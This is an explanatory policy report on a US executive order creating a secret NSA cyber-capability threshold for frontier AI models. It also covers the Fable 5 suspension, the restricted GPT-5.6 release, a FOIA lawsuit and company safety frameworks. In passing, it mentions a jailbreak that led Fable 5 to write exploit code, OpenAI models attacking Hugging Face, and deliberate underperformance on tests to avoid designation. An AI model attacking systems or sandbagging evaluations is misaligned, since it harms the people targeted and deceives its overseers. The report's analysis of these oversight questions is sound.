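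The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If the NSA wrongly designated Osprey, or gave early access only to Northlight's competitors, Northlight could not sue for a breach of the order. It would have to find another law that the government had broken.

A company that stays out faces no penalty under the order. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expect that it could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts and getting federal cybersecurity resources.

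### What exactly is secret

The order classifies less than people often assume. It applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process and to nothing else in Section 3.

| Item | Wording of the order | Public knowledge in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarking process | Classified | No tasks, harness or scoring rule |
| Threshold | No separate rule on secrecy | No cut-off |
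| Assessments | Agencies share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No results |
| Voluntary framework | Not classified, but no duty to publish it | Press accounts from unnamed sources |
| Designations | No duty to publish them | No model that the government has publicly named |

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the threshold is classified too. That may well be true, because a published score would reveal something about the test. But the claim goes further than the order's wording, under which the agencies could keep the exercises secret and still publish the share of them a model has to solve.

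The public doesn't know whether the threshold is a single number. The order would also allow the NSA to require a minimum score on each of several tests, compare every new model with an existing one, or let its experts weigh the results.

Ropes & Gray warn that a developer may therefore be unable to tell in advance whether the threshold covers its model. The agencies also did not have to publish a draft for comment, as federal regulators usually do when they set a standard. Northlight can ask about Osprey, but it has no right to learn how close the result was. Levi and colleagues advise developers to make sure they have staff with security clearances, without whom a company might not be able to discuss the test at all.

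### What leaked of the framework

In early July, officials were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and access with companies, and an announcement seemed possible within a week, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft.

On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline. The official would not release it, and said the government doesn't have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it is unclassified. The official was discussing the voluntary framework and did not mention the benchmark or the threshold. The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including, according to Forlini, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms.

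People who had been briefed on the meetings then described the contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a covered frontier model has to meet three conditions:

- it is closed-source
- it has state-of-the-art capabilities
- it presents national security risks

The framework doesn't clearly define the second or the third.

The first condition excludes open models, which anyone can download. If Northlight released Osprey as an open model, the framework would not cover it, however good it was at hacking. Yet testing before release is especially valuable for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. The exclusion matters little while open models are well behind the best closed ones, but it will matter more if they catch up.

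"State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, like the EU's high-impact capabilities, and it is similarly unclear how many models it covers. Axios' sources expected it to exclude many companies with less advanced systems, which suggests that it covers a narrow range of models but doesn't show where the cutoff is.

The reported phrase "national security risks" may cover more than the order, which asks only for a benchmark of cyber capabilities. Bearman had urged the government to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the speeding up of AI research. The phrase could include all of these, but the government would need evidence beyond its cyber test to assess them.

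According to the leak, Northlight would have to keep Osprey in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, limit its own employees' access and log who used the model. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, but under the order only the NSA Director can make the determination.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which gives testers something like the finished product. But this does little about models that companies use internally for months or never release, such as one of those that attacked Hugging Face. O'Brien had asked the government to include internal models.

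### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

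The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.

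Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to check. If the claim is right, the jailbreak didn't reveal any ability attackers lacked. The government could reply that a small hole in the safeguards suggests larger ones. The safeguards restricted a model that Anthropic itself calls better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

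The dispute was therefore mainly about how well the safeguards worked, which a capability threshold doesn't settle. Even if the NSA had finished its benchmark and designated the underlying model, someone would still have had to decide whether this jailbreak was serious enough to justify a recall.

Anthropic says there is no agreed standard for such a decision. It has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four questions:

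- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests.

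Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to the release. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but he did not tie the decision to a test score.

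The Commerce Department acted under its power over exports, not under Executive Order 14409. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known time that power was used in this way. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites reporting by Axios that an official said the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The same official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, a condition Anthropic could not meet by changing the model.

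### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to around 20 companies. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices had asked for the limit, one responsible for cybersecurity (the Office of the National Cyber Director) and the other for science and technology policy. Lutnick also wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

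Axios' source said the reason was "Mythos-like" capability. This is a kind of threshold, since it compares a new model with one that had already alarmed officials, but the source did not name a test for it.

OpenAI reached a different conclusion using its own threshold. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) places the model, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, below the "Critical" cyber level in the company's safety framework. The model found bugs in the code behind two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI added that such thresholds can't cover every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

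OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but was holding a limited preview at the government's request (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

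OpenAI nevertheless describes the arrangement as voluntary. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) explains that, in practice, the company sent the government names and got feedback on them. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which followed the next day.

OpenAI linked the preview to the order, although the order's framework didn't exist yet. The limited release looks like an early version of the trusted-partner stage. But the order didn't allow officials to require such a release, so it provided at most a plan, and the approval depended on OpenAI's willingness to wait.

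### How voluntary the system is

The events of the summer had different legal foundations:

| Event | Basis | Connection with the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Binding export-control directive | None that the government has stated |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June to July | White House request | OpenAI presented it as a stopgap until the framework was ready |
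| Government access to Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber before release, July | Google's cooperation | Took place before the framework was finished |

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result licensing in all but name. It argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, also describes an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules.

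The order of events supports this argument. Officials asked Anthropic to pause, it declined, and they used a binding power. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted terms it openly disliked. But Axios' source says OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so its cooperation did not begin with the threat. The threat better explains why OpenAI accepted the government's role in choosing its customers.

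Section 3(c) of the order prevents anyone from reading that section as permission for a licensing system. It doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using powers it gets from other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. The Center for American Progress therefore goes too far when it calls the directive a stark contradiction of the order, though the directive did make the assurance in Section 3(c) much less valuable to developers.

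Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and still lost the model three days after release. Section 3 does not exempt a reviewed model from later action. Northlight could give the government 30 days with Osprey, accept its choice of partners, and still receive an export directive the following week.

Some critics of the summer's events don't object to government power over releases. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on a statute. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and wants Congress to add disclosure and court review. Under such a law, a company would know which official could stop its model and where to appeal.

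Both cases came before the framework was complete. No developer is publicly known to have refused to take part since August, so it isn't clear whether officials would use export controls again. Northlight's lawyers would have only one refusal to base their advice on, and it led to Anthropic losing its two newest models for more than two weeks.

### The position in early December 2026

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

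No model appears to have been publicly named as a covered frontier model. The NSA may have designated none, or it may have designated several and told only their developers.

The order assigns its tasks to offices, so a new office-holder inherits them without any change to the text. The NSA Director has to consult Michael Kratsios, the President's assistant for science and technology, among others. In October, the President announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, with a report due in 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the new body without mentioning any transfer of the NSA Director's decision to it.

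The name comes from a separate order of 29 September, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the order does not change earlier presidential actions, so the wording of Executive Order 14409 stands. Kratsios must propose a new legal definition, which could affect later rules.

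On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord, a separate voluntary commitment. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they set dates concerning auditors, board committees and internal controls. None of the dates concerns the cyber threshold.

The order doesn't name CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, and leaves its role unclear. The departments must consult Commerce, through NIST, when they design the benchmark and the framework, but Commerce is not among the officials the NSA Director must consult on the determination.

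CAISI has more public experience with this work than the NSA. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, and other leading developers joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes a new regulatory checkpoint. During the suspension of Fable 5, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

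A developer can therefore give a model to CAISI without asking the NSA for a designation. This may suit foreign companies in particular. Ropes & Gray expects that handing a model to an American intelligence agency could raise security concerns in a company's home country. It is not public whether the NSA uses CAISI's results, or what happens if the two disagree about a model.

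## What outsiders can check when the threshold is secret

A developer that asks the NSA about its model should get an answer, but almost everyone else affected by the classified threshold depends on leaks, lawsuits and whatever companies choose to tell them. The table lists the ways to get information as of early December 2026.

| Outsider | Main route | What it can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Asking the government about its own model | Whether the model is covered, and the framework's terms if officials share them |
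| Smaller rival | The same question, if its model is closed | Whether its own model is covered, but not which other models are |
| Customer | Asking its supplier | Whatever the supplier knows and is free to repeat |
| Auditor or researcher | Its own tests, and government assessments if agencies share them | How capable a model is, but not how close it is to the cut-off |
| Congress | Letters, hearings, subpoenas and classified briefings | Potentially everything, though members can't repeat classified material in public |
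| Court | A lawsuit | Records that bear on the case, which a judge can read in private |
| Allied government | Private talks with Washington, and its own tests | Whatever US officials decide to share |

### Developers, rivals and customers

The order itself provides only the developer's route, which is to ask about its own model. If the answer for Osprey is yes, Northlight knows that the model is over the threshold, but not necessarily which ability put it there.

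Officials went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August, but those without an invitation learned nothing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Leaving them out made some sense, since the framework reportedly excludes open models. But a small company deciding whether to release its next model openly would want to know what it would avoid by doing so.

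Customers have no way of their own to check a secret threshold. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, which makes drafting software for litigators. He discovered the June directive against Anthropic when he lost access to Fable 5 in the middle of a working day, with four large projects under way. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), a statement for the lawsuit described below, he explains that changing models sets his development back by weeks. He now has to decide whether to move engineers from the product to backup systems, and he can't tell whether that would be prudent or a waste.

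Publishing the framework might help him less than he expects. The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 under its export powers, which the framework may not mention. Legion's lawyers could read all of it and still not be able to tell a customer whether the government might suspend a model overnight.

Investors have a similar difficulty. Tom Chavez, whose firm starts and funds AI companies, is launching software that sends each task to the most suitable frontier model. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026), he says the secrecy severely impedes that work because the software depends on knowing what each model can do and whether it will stay available. He does not object to strict rules and has built companies under strict privacy laws. Some existed only because those laws were public and other businesses needed help complying with them.

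### Auditors, legislators, courts and allies

An outside evaluator can test Osprey with Northlight's permission, but has no official cut-off to compare the result with. The *CAISI Letter* from Senator Budd's office (2026) reads the order as letting the NSA Director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Evaluators may also have lost a public point of comparison. In June, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026), an article on a small news site, reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models.

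Congress has the strongest legal tools, but in public it has mostly relied on letters, which departments don't have to answer. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), sent in August, complains that Commerce and Anthropic settled the June suspension "outside of public view". A committee can issue a subpoena, and members can get classified briefings, but a member who has seen the threshold can't explain it to voters.

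Josh Becker, a California senator, wanted to know whether SB 813, the state's bill on independent verification organisations, should incorporate, complement or depart from the federal framework. In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, Becker (2026) says no member of the legislature may read the framework. He adds that federal officials have suggested federal law may override state AI laws, so California risked conflict with a framework its legislators couldn't read. The governor signed SB 813 in September while the framework was still unpublished.

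A court can see much more, but only if somebody sues and the case lasts. Legion challenged the June directive on 23 June. The government withdrew the directive a week later, Legion dropped the case, and no judge ruled on the criteria.

Anthropic got further in a separate dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and denied it the notice that due process requires. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, the case record included emails between Anthropic's chief executive and a senior defence official. Judges can evidently examine a national-security decision closely. But Anthropic had a public designation to challenge. A company that the NSA quietly left off a list of trusted partners might never learn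 of the decision.

Allied governments can run their own tests, as AISI does in London, but the results don't reveal where the US government has set its threshold. An ally that already exchanges intelligence with the NSA could ask privately, but the public can't know whether any ally has asked or what it was told.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The main attempt to get the framework published is a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States. On 7 August, four days after an official told reporters the framework was complete, the group filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sent the requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

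The group asked for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked for the equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies share information about software vulnerabilities and fix them.

The group wanted a quick answer. ONCD replied that it would take more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the Bureau didn't reply within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to speed up a request. The Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the group to deliver the request another way.

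On 1 September the group sued all four and asked the court to order them to produce the records by 30 September, when the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relies on were due to expire. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that Congress needed the records before deciding whether to renew those protections.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group's web page on the case, says Americans deserve answers about how the White House decides which models to approve. The suit is narrower, since Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the group does not seek classified information and that the benchmarks and coverage thresholds "are not the subject of these requests". Even a complete victory would leave the threshold secret, though it could let the public read the rules around it.

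By mid-September the government had released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes pictures of them, which show mostly grey blocks. Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, learned almost nothing except that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

On 15 September the group narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms GOLD EAGLE gives to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would not release any of them, even in part.

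It did supply what lawyers call a Vaughn index, a list of each withheld record with the reason for withholding it. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) had asked for one at the outset. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
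| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE. The government cited the draft order, written nine days before the President signed the final one, as the legal authority for both programmes.

### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. The government's letter says disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This claim is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the document afterwards.

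Protect Democracy relies on the order, which classifies only the benchmarking, but officials can classify a document even if the order doesn't require it. The framework might also quote parts of the test. The agencies would then normally have to black out those parts and release the rest, which they say they can't reasonably do.

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps secret. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. The Act seems a poor fit for the framework, which the government wrote and showed to companies. A list of proposed partners came from companies, but a customer's name is not obviously information about a cyber threat.

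Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, fits the 28 messages better because the government says the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that the AI companies submitted to ONCD. A company has an ordinary commercial reason to hide its best customers from its competitors. But the exemption would not justify hiding any written standard that officials used to approve or reject a name.

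Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government claims three privileges:

- presidential communications
- the deliberative process, meaning advice and drafts that precede a decision
- communications between a lawyer and a client

All three could plausibly apply to the draft order, which includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department's advisers to the executive branch. The claim looks weaker for the framework because officials had finished it and gone through it with outside companies, so it was no longer a draft and arguably no longer internal.

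A judge who reaches these claims would usually decide them afresh, read the exemptions narrowly and put the burden on the agency, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an earlier FOIA case. National-security claims are harder to defeat in practice because judges tend to defer to officials about what would cause harm. According to the Department of Justice's summary of *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a case about intelligence records, the central question under Exemptions 1 and 3 was whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. Seven pages of participation terms might reveal very little of that kind, but outsiders can't tell without reading them.

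Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and none seems to have become public since.

The index is more informative than the 132 pages. It gives the framework's title, length and date, and indicates that officials work from names the AI companies supply. According to the index, the 28 messages cleared partners for access to "a covered model", which suggests the government has treated at least one model as covered. But this is weak evidence of a formal designation, because the earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished.

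### Reasons for keeping the test secret

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national-security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

A test loses its value once developers can train on it. If the NSA published its exercises, Northlight could teach Osprey the answers, or teach it to fail only those exercises to avoid designation. This is the best reason for secrecy, but it applies only to the exercises. The government could still describe what it tests and how it scores the results, just as a driving examiner can publish the required skills and the number of permitted faults without revealing the route.

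Publishing a test can also reveal what the state fears or what it can do. Foreign hackers who saw an exercise built around an unrepaired flaw in a particular water-pump controller would learn that the flaw exists and that the NSA knows about it. Even a general description could do harm if it showed which kinds of network the government thinks it can't defend. But agencies can choose how much detail to give. AISI, for example, publishes the outline of its simulated attack, the number of steps and each model's results. The risk also isn't a reason to keep the criteria for choosing a trusted partner secret.

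Finally, developers that know the threshold have an incentive to build models that score just below it. If the threshold were 60, Northlight might stop training at 59 or hand over a version deliberately made to perform badly. If the threshold is in the right place, a developer that stops at 59 has done what the government wanted.

Deliberate underperformance is a real problem, and keeping the threshold secret only partly prevents it. A dishonest developer that didn't know the cut-off could still make its model fail nearly every task, but that would look suspicious next to the model's other results, whereas a score just below a known cut-off might not. Independent elicitation by the government's own testers would give more protection than secrecy.

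### Reasons against

The usual complaint is that developers can't predict their duties. Northlight has to plan Osprey's release, its contracts and its staffing before it knows whether the government will want 30 days with the model. The government's best answer is that Northlight can ask well before release, and that the framework is voluntary anyway. That is a decent answer for a large developer, but it doesn't help Legion, which can't ask about a model it only uses.

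Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Within about six weeks of OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety organisation, published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. The Protect Democracy complaint contrasts these publications with the federal review, where the same evaluators can't find out whether the government tests for that kind of failure.

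The government could reply that it can brief those evaluators privately, and that several agencies help design the benchmark, so more than one set of experts would have to miss a mistake. These checks may catch an arithmetic error, but they are less likely to catch a mistake the agencies share, such as treating a weak harness as normal.

The third objection is about favouritism. During the June suspension, about 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before everyone else. Legion wasn't among them, and Rothrock doesn't know whether any of his competitors were. He concedes that the criteria in the withheld records might be careful and even-handed, but complains that outsiders can't tell whether they are.

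Chavez goes further and argues that secret rules favour established companies, because only they have the government-relations staff and the invitations. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". All of them have taken a side in the lawsuit, and none has produced evidence that officials favoured a particular partner. But the secrecy would conceal such evidence, and Judge Lin's finding of retaliation against Anthropic gives the worry some factual basis.

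The best argument against publishing partners' names is that it could expose customer relationships and help attackers identify which organisations hold a powerful model. The government could address both concerns by publishing the criteria without the names.

The arguments for secrecy are strong for the exercises, moderate for the cut-off and weak for the framework. The cut-off means little by itself. Knowing that a model must solve 60% of some exercises doesn't help Northlight much if it has never seen an exercise, so publishing the 60% would do little harm.

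### What yes-or-no answers give away

The government also reveals a little about the cut-off whenever it answers a developer's question. In an invented example, the secret test gives scores from 0 to 100, the cut-off is 60, and the developer Northlight has built a copy of the test that gives the same scores. At first, Northlight knows only that the cut-off is between 0 and 100. Each time, it asks about a model that scores in the middle of the remaining range.

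| Score of the model | Government's answer | Cut-off must lie between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Not covered | 50 and 100 |
| 75 | Covered | 50 and 75 |
| 62.5 | Covered | 50 and 62.5 |
| 56.25 | Not covered | 56.25 and 62.5 |
| 59.375 | Not covered | 59.375 and 62.5 |

After n answers, the remaining range is 100 / 2ⁿ points wide. Five answers leave 100 / 32, or about 3 points. A yes-or-no answer can't be guaranteed to cut the range by more than half, so halving is the fastest method Northlight can rely on.

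Real developers would learn the cut-off much more slowly. They can't build a model to score exactly 62.5. If Northlight's five models instead scored 30, 45, 55, 70 and 85, Northlight would learn only that the cut-off lies between 55 and 70. It also wouldn't have a perfect copy of the test, and chance variation between runs would make answers near the cut-off unreliable. The NSA may change the cut-off between questions, or it may not use a single number.

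Northlight could find the threshold faster by asking about several saved versions of one model, each a little more capable than the last. The NSA could prevent this by refusing repeat questions about nearly identical models. Developers could also compare answers if their confidentiality agreements allowed it.

Only companies that ask get this leaked information. After a few years the largest developers might have a fair idea of where the threshold is, while a start-up with its first frontier model would have none. The threshold would then be secret mostly from smaller companies, which is close to what Chavez fears, even if nobody intended it.

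### A public screen with a secret test

US export rules for encryption show that a government can publish the criteria for which products need review without revealing exactly how officials weigh the answers exporters give. The Export Administration Regulations state which products they control, broadly including those that use a symmetric key (a secret number that both locks and unlocks a message) longer than 56 bits. Exporters can classify many ordinary products themselves. For more sensitive products, they send the Commerce Department answers to a published questionnaire and normally wait 30 days before shipping under the relevant licence exception.

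The AI equivalent would be a published screen followed by the NSA's secret test. If the screen were 10^26 operations of training compute, Heron's developer would know that the secret test didn't apply to it, and Osprey's developer would know that it did. Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute in much the same way. Small companies would gain the most, because most could rule themselves out without hiring anyone with a security clearance.

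The drawback is that a small model built for hacking would never reach the test. The government could keep the power to call in such a model, as the European Commission can under Annex XIII, but then companies with models below the screen would be somewhat less certain of avoiding the test. Encryption is also an easier subject, because key length is a fixed property that anyone can read from the design, while training compute is only a proxy for skill at hacking.

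### Cleared auditors and reports to Congress

One answer to the Federation of American Scientists' worry about uncaught mistakes is to let a few outside auditors with security clearances see the exercises, the scoring and the cut-off. They could repeat a sample of the tests and publish a short conclusion about whether the NSA applied the same standard to every company. The public would have to trust the auditors, but would no longer depend solely on the agency that made the decision.

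Companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA. Nothing in the announcement gives these auditors access to the NSA's test.

Who employs the auditor also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology, discussing a different proposal, notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That makes sense for checking companies, but a government auditor checking the NSA would need to answer to someone other than the officials who set the threshold, most obviously Congress.

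Congress could also require the NSA to report to it directly. A classified annex could list every model tested, its score and the cut-off, and a public part could describe the method in general terms. Committees already handle intelligence programmes this way. But members have little time and few technical staff, so they may not read a reassuring report. An audit would give them something to compare the report with.

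The Center for American Progress calls for disclosure and court review. The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026), a House bill from July, proposes federal oversight of frontier AI. Its full title, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, suggests that it concerns outside checks.

### Statistics, reasons and appeals

The government could easily publish annual figures on how many models it tested, how many it designated and how long the reviews took. If developers asked about 12 models and the NSA designated nine, the public would learn that the threshold catches most of the models developers ask about, but almost nothing about the score. With so few developers, quarterly figures might identify a particular model, so annual ones would be safer.

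It might be even more useful for the government to publish how many organisations companies had proposed as trusted partners, how many it had rejected, and how many in each group were small businesses. If it approved 90% of the large companies and 20% of the small ones, that would be some evidence for Chavez's claim, but not proof, because large companies may also have better security. The figures would be easier to interpret if NIST published the criteria for partners, as the Federation of American Scientists has proposed.

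Written reasons would help the individual company. A letter giving Osprey's score of 61 and the cut-off of 60 would reveal the threshold, but one stating that Osprey "moved through a defended network without human help" would reveal only the kind of ability that mattered. Northlight could then check that finding against its own tests. A company refused as a trusted partner could also get a reason, such as poor physical security, and fix the problem.

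An appeal would let someone correct a mistake before it did much harm. A reviewer with a clearance, from outside the testing team, could repeat the runs or examine the transcripts. The review would have to be quick, because a decision after the 30 days would be of little use to Northlight. Since the order gives companies no enforceable rights, a binding appeal would probably need a statute. Until then, the NSA could offer an internal review voluntarily, much as developers offer their models.

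## Whether signatories of one text apply one standard

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. According to the UK government, a company that couldn't keep a risk below that threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". On paper, this commitment is stricter than California's SB 53, which gives nobody the power to stop a release.

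According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. The signatories agreed to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but did not need anyone's approval. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise even if one released a model that the other would have withheld.

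The commitments led companies to publish safety policies, though Anthropic and OpenAI had written theirs before the Seoul summit. A March 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42, among others. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

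### Three companies' thresholds side by side

The table summarises three of these policies: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (as rewritten in February 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this to many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No separate threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
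| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps people with basic training make a known weapon. Critical: helps an expert make a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological one without human involvement | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic training make and use known weapons. CB-2: significantly helps expert teams make new ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
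| AI research | High: is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top research teams | Substantially speeds up AI progress compared with historical rates, or automates the work of any Google team that improves AI |

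None of these descriptions specifies a task, a test harness or a number of runs. OpenAI's "a fifth of the time" comes closest to a cut-off, but it describes an effect on a company's research, which no one can measure in a test before release.

Suppose Osprey, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, tripled the 2024 pace of AI progress. That is well short of OpenAI's fivefold figure, although OpenAI could still rate Osprey Critical if the model had fully automated research. Google DeepMind would probably call a threefold increase substantial. It is hard to predict whether Anthropic would call it dramatic.

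The biological thresholds look more alike, since both OpenAI's and Anthropic's concern help given to people with basic training. But OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. If a new model helps a novice no more than last year's models did, its help can still count as a large increase over 2021, while a company that compared it with today's tools could find no increase.

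### Why "Critical" doesn't convert into CB-2

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach it. The Anthropic policy in the table has no cyber level, so a customer can't tell from the lack of a label whether Anthropic's Mythos 5 is safer than Astra or equally dangerous.

Anthropic's two biological levels correspond only roughly to OpenAI's. CB-1 is close to High and CB-2 to Critical, but the two companies separate the lower level from the higher one differently. Anthropic asks mainly whether the weapon is new. OpenAI asks that too, but it also rates as Critical any model that can make a known biological weapon by itself, using laboratory equipment. Anthropic would still put a known weapon made this way under CB-1.

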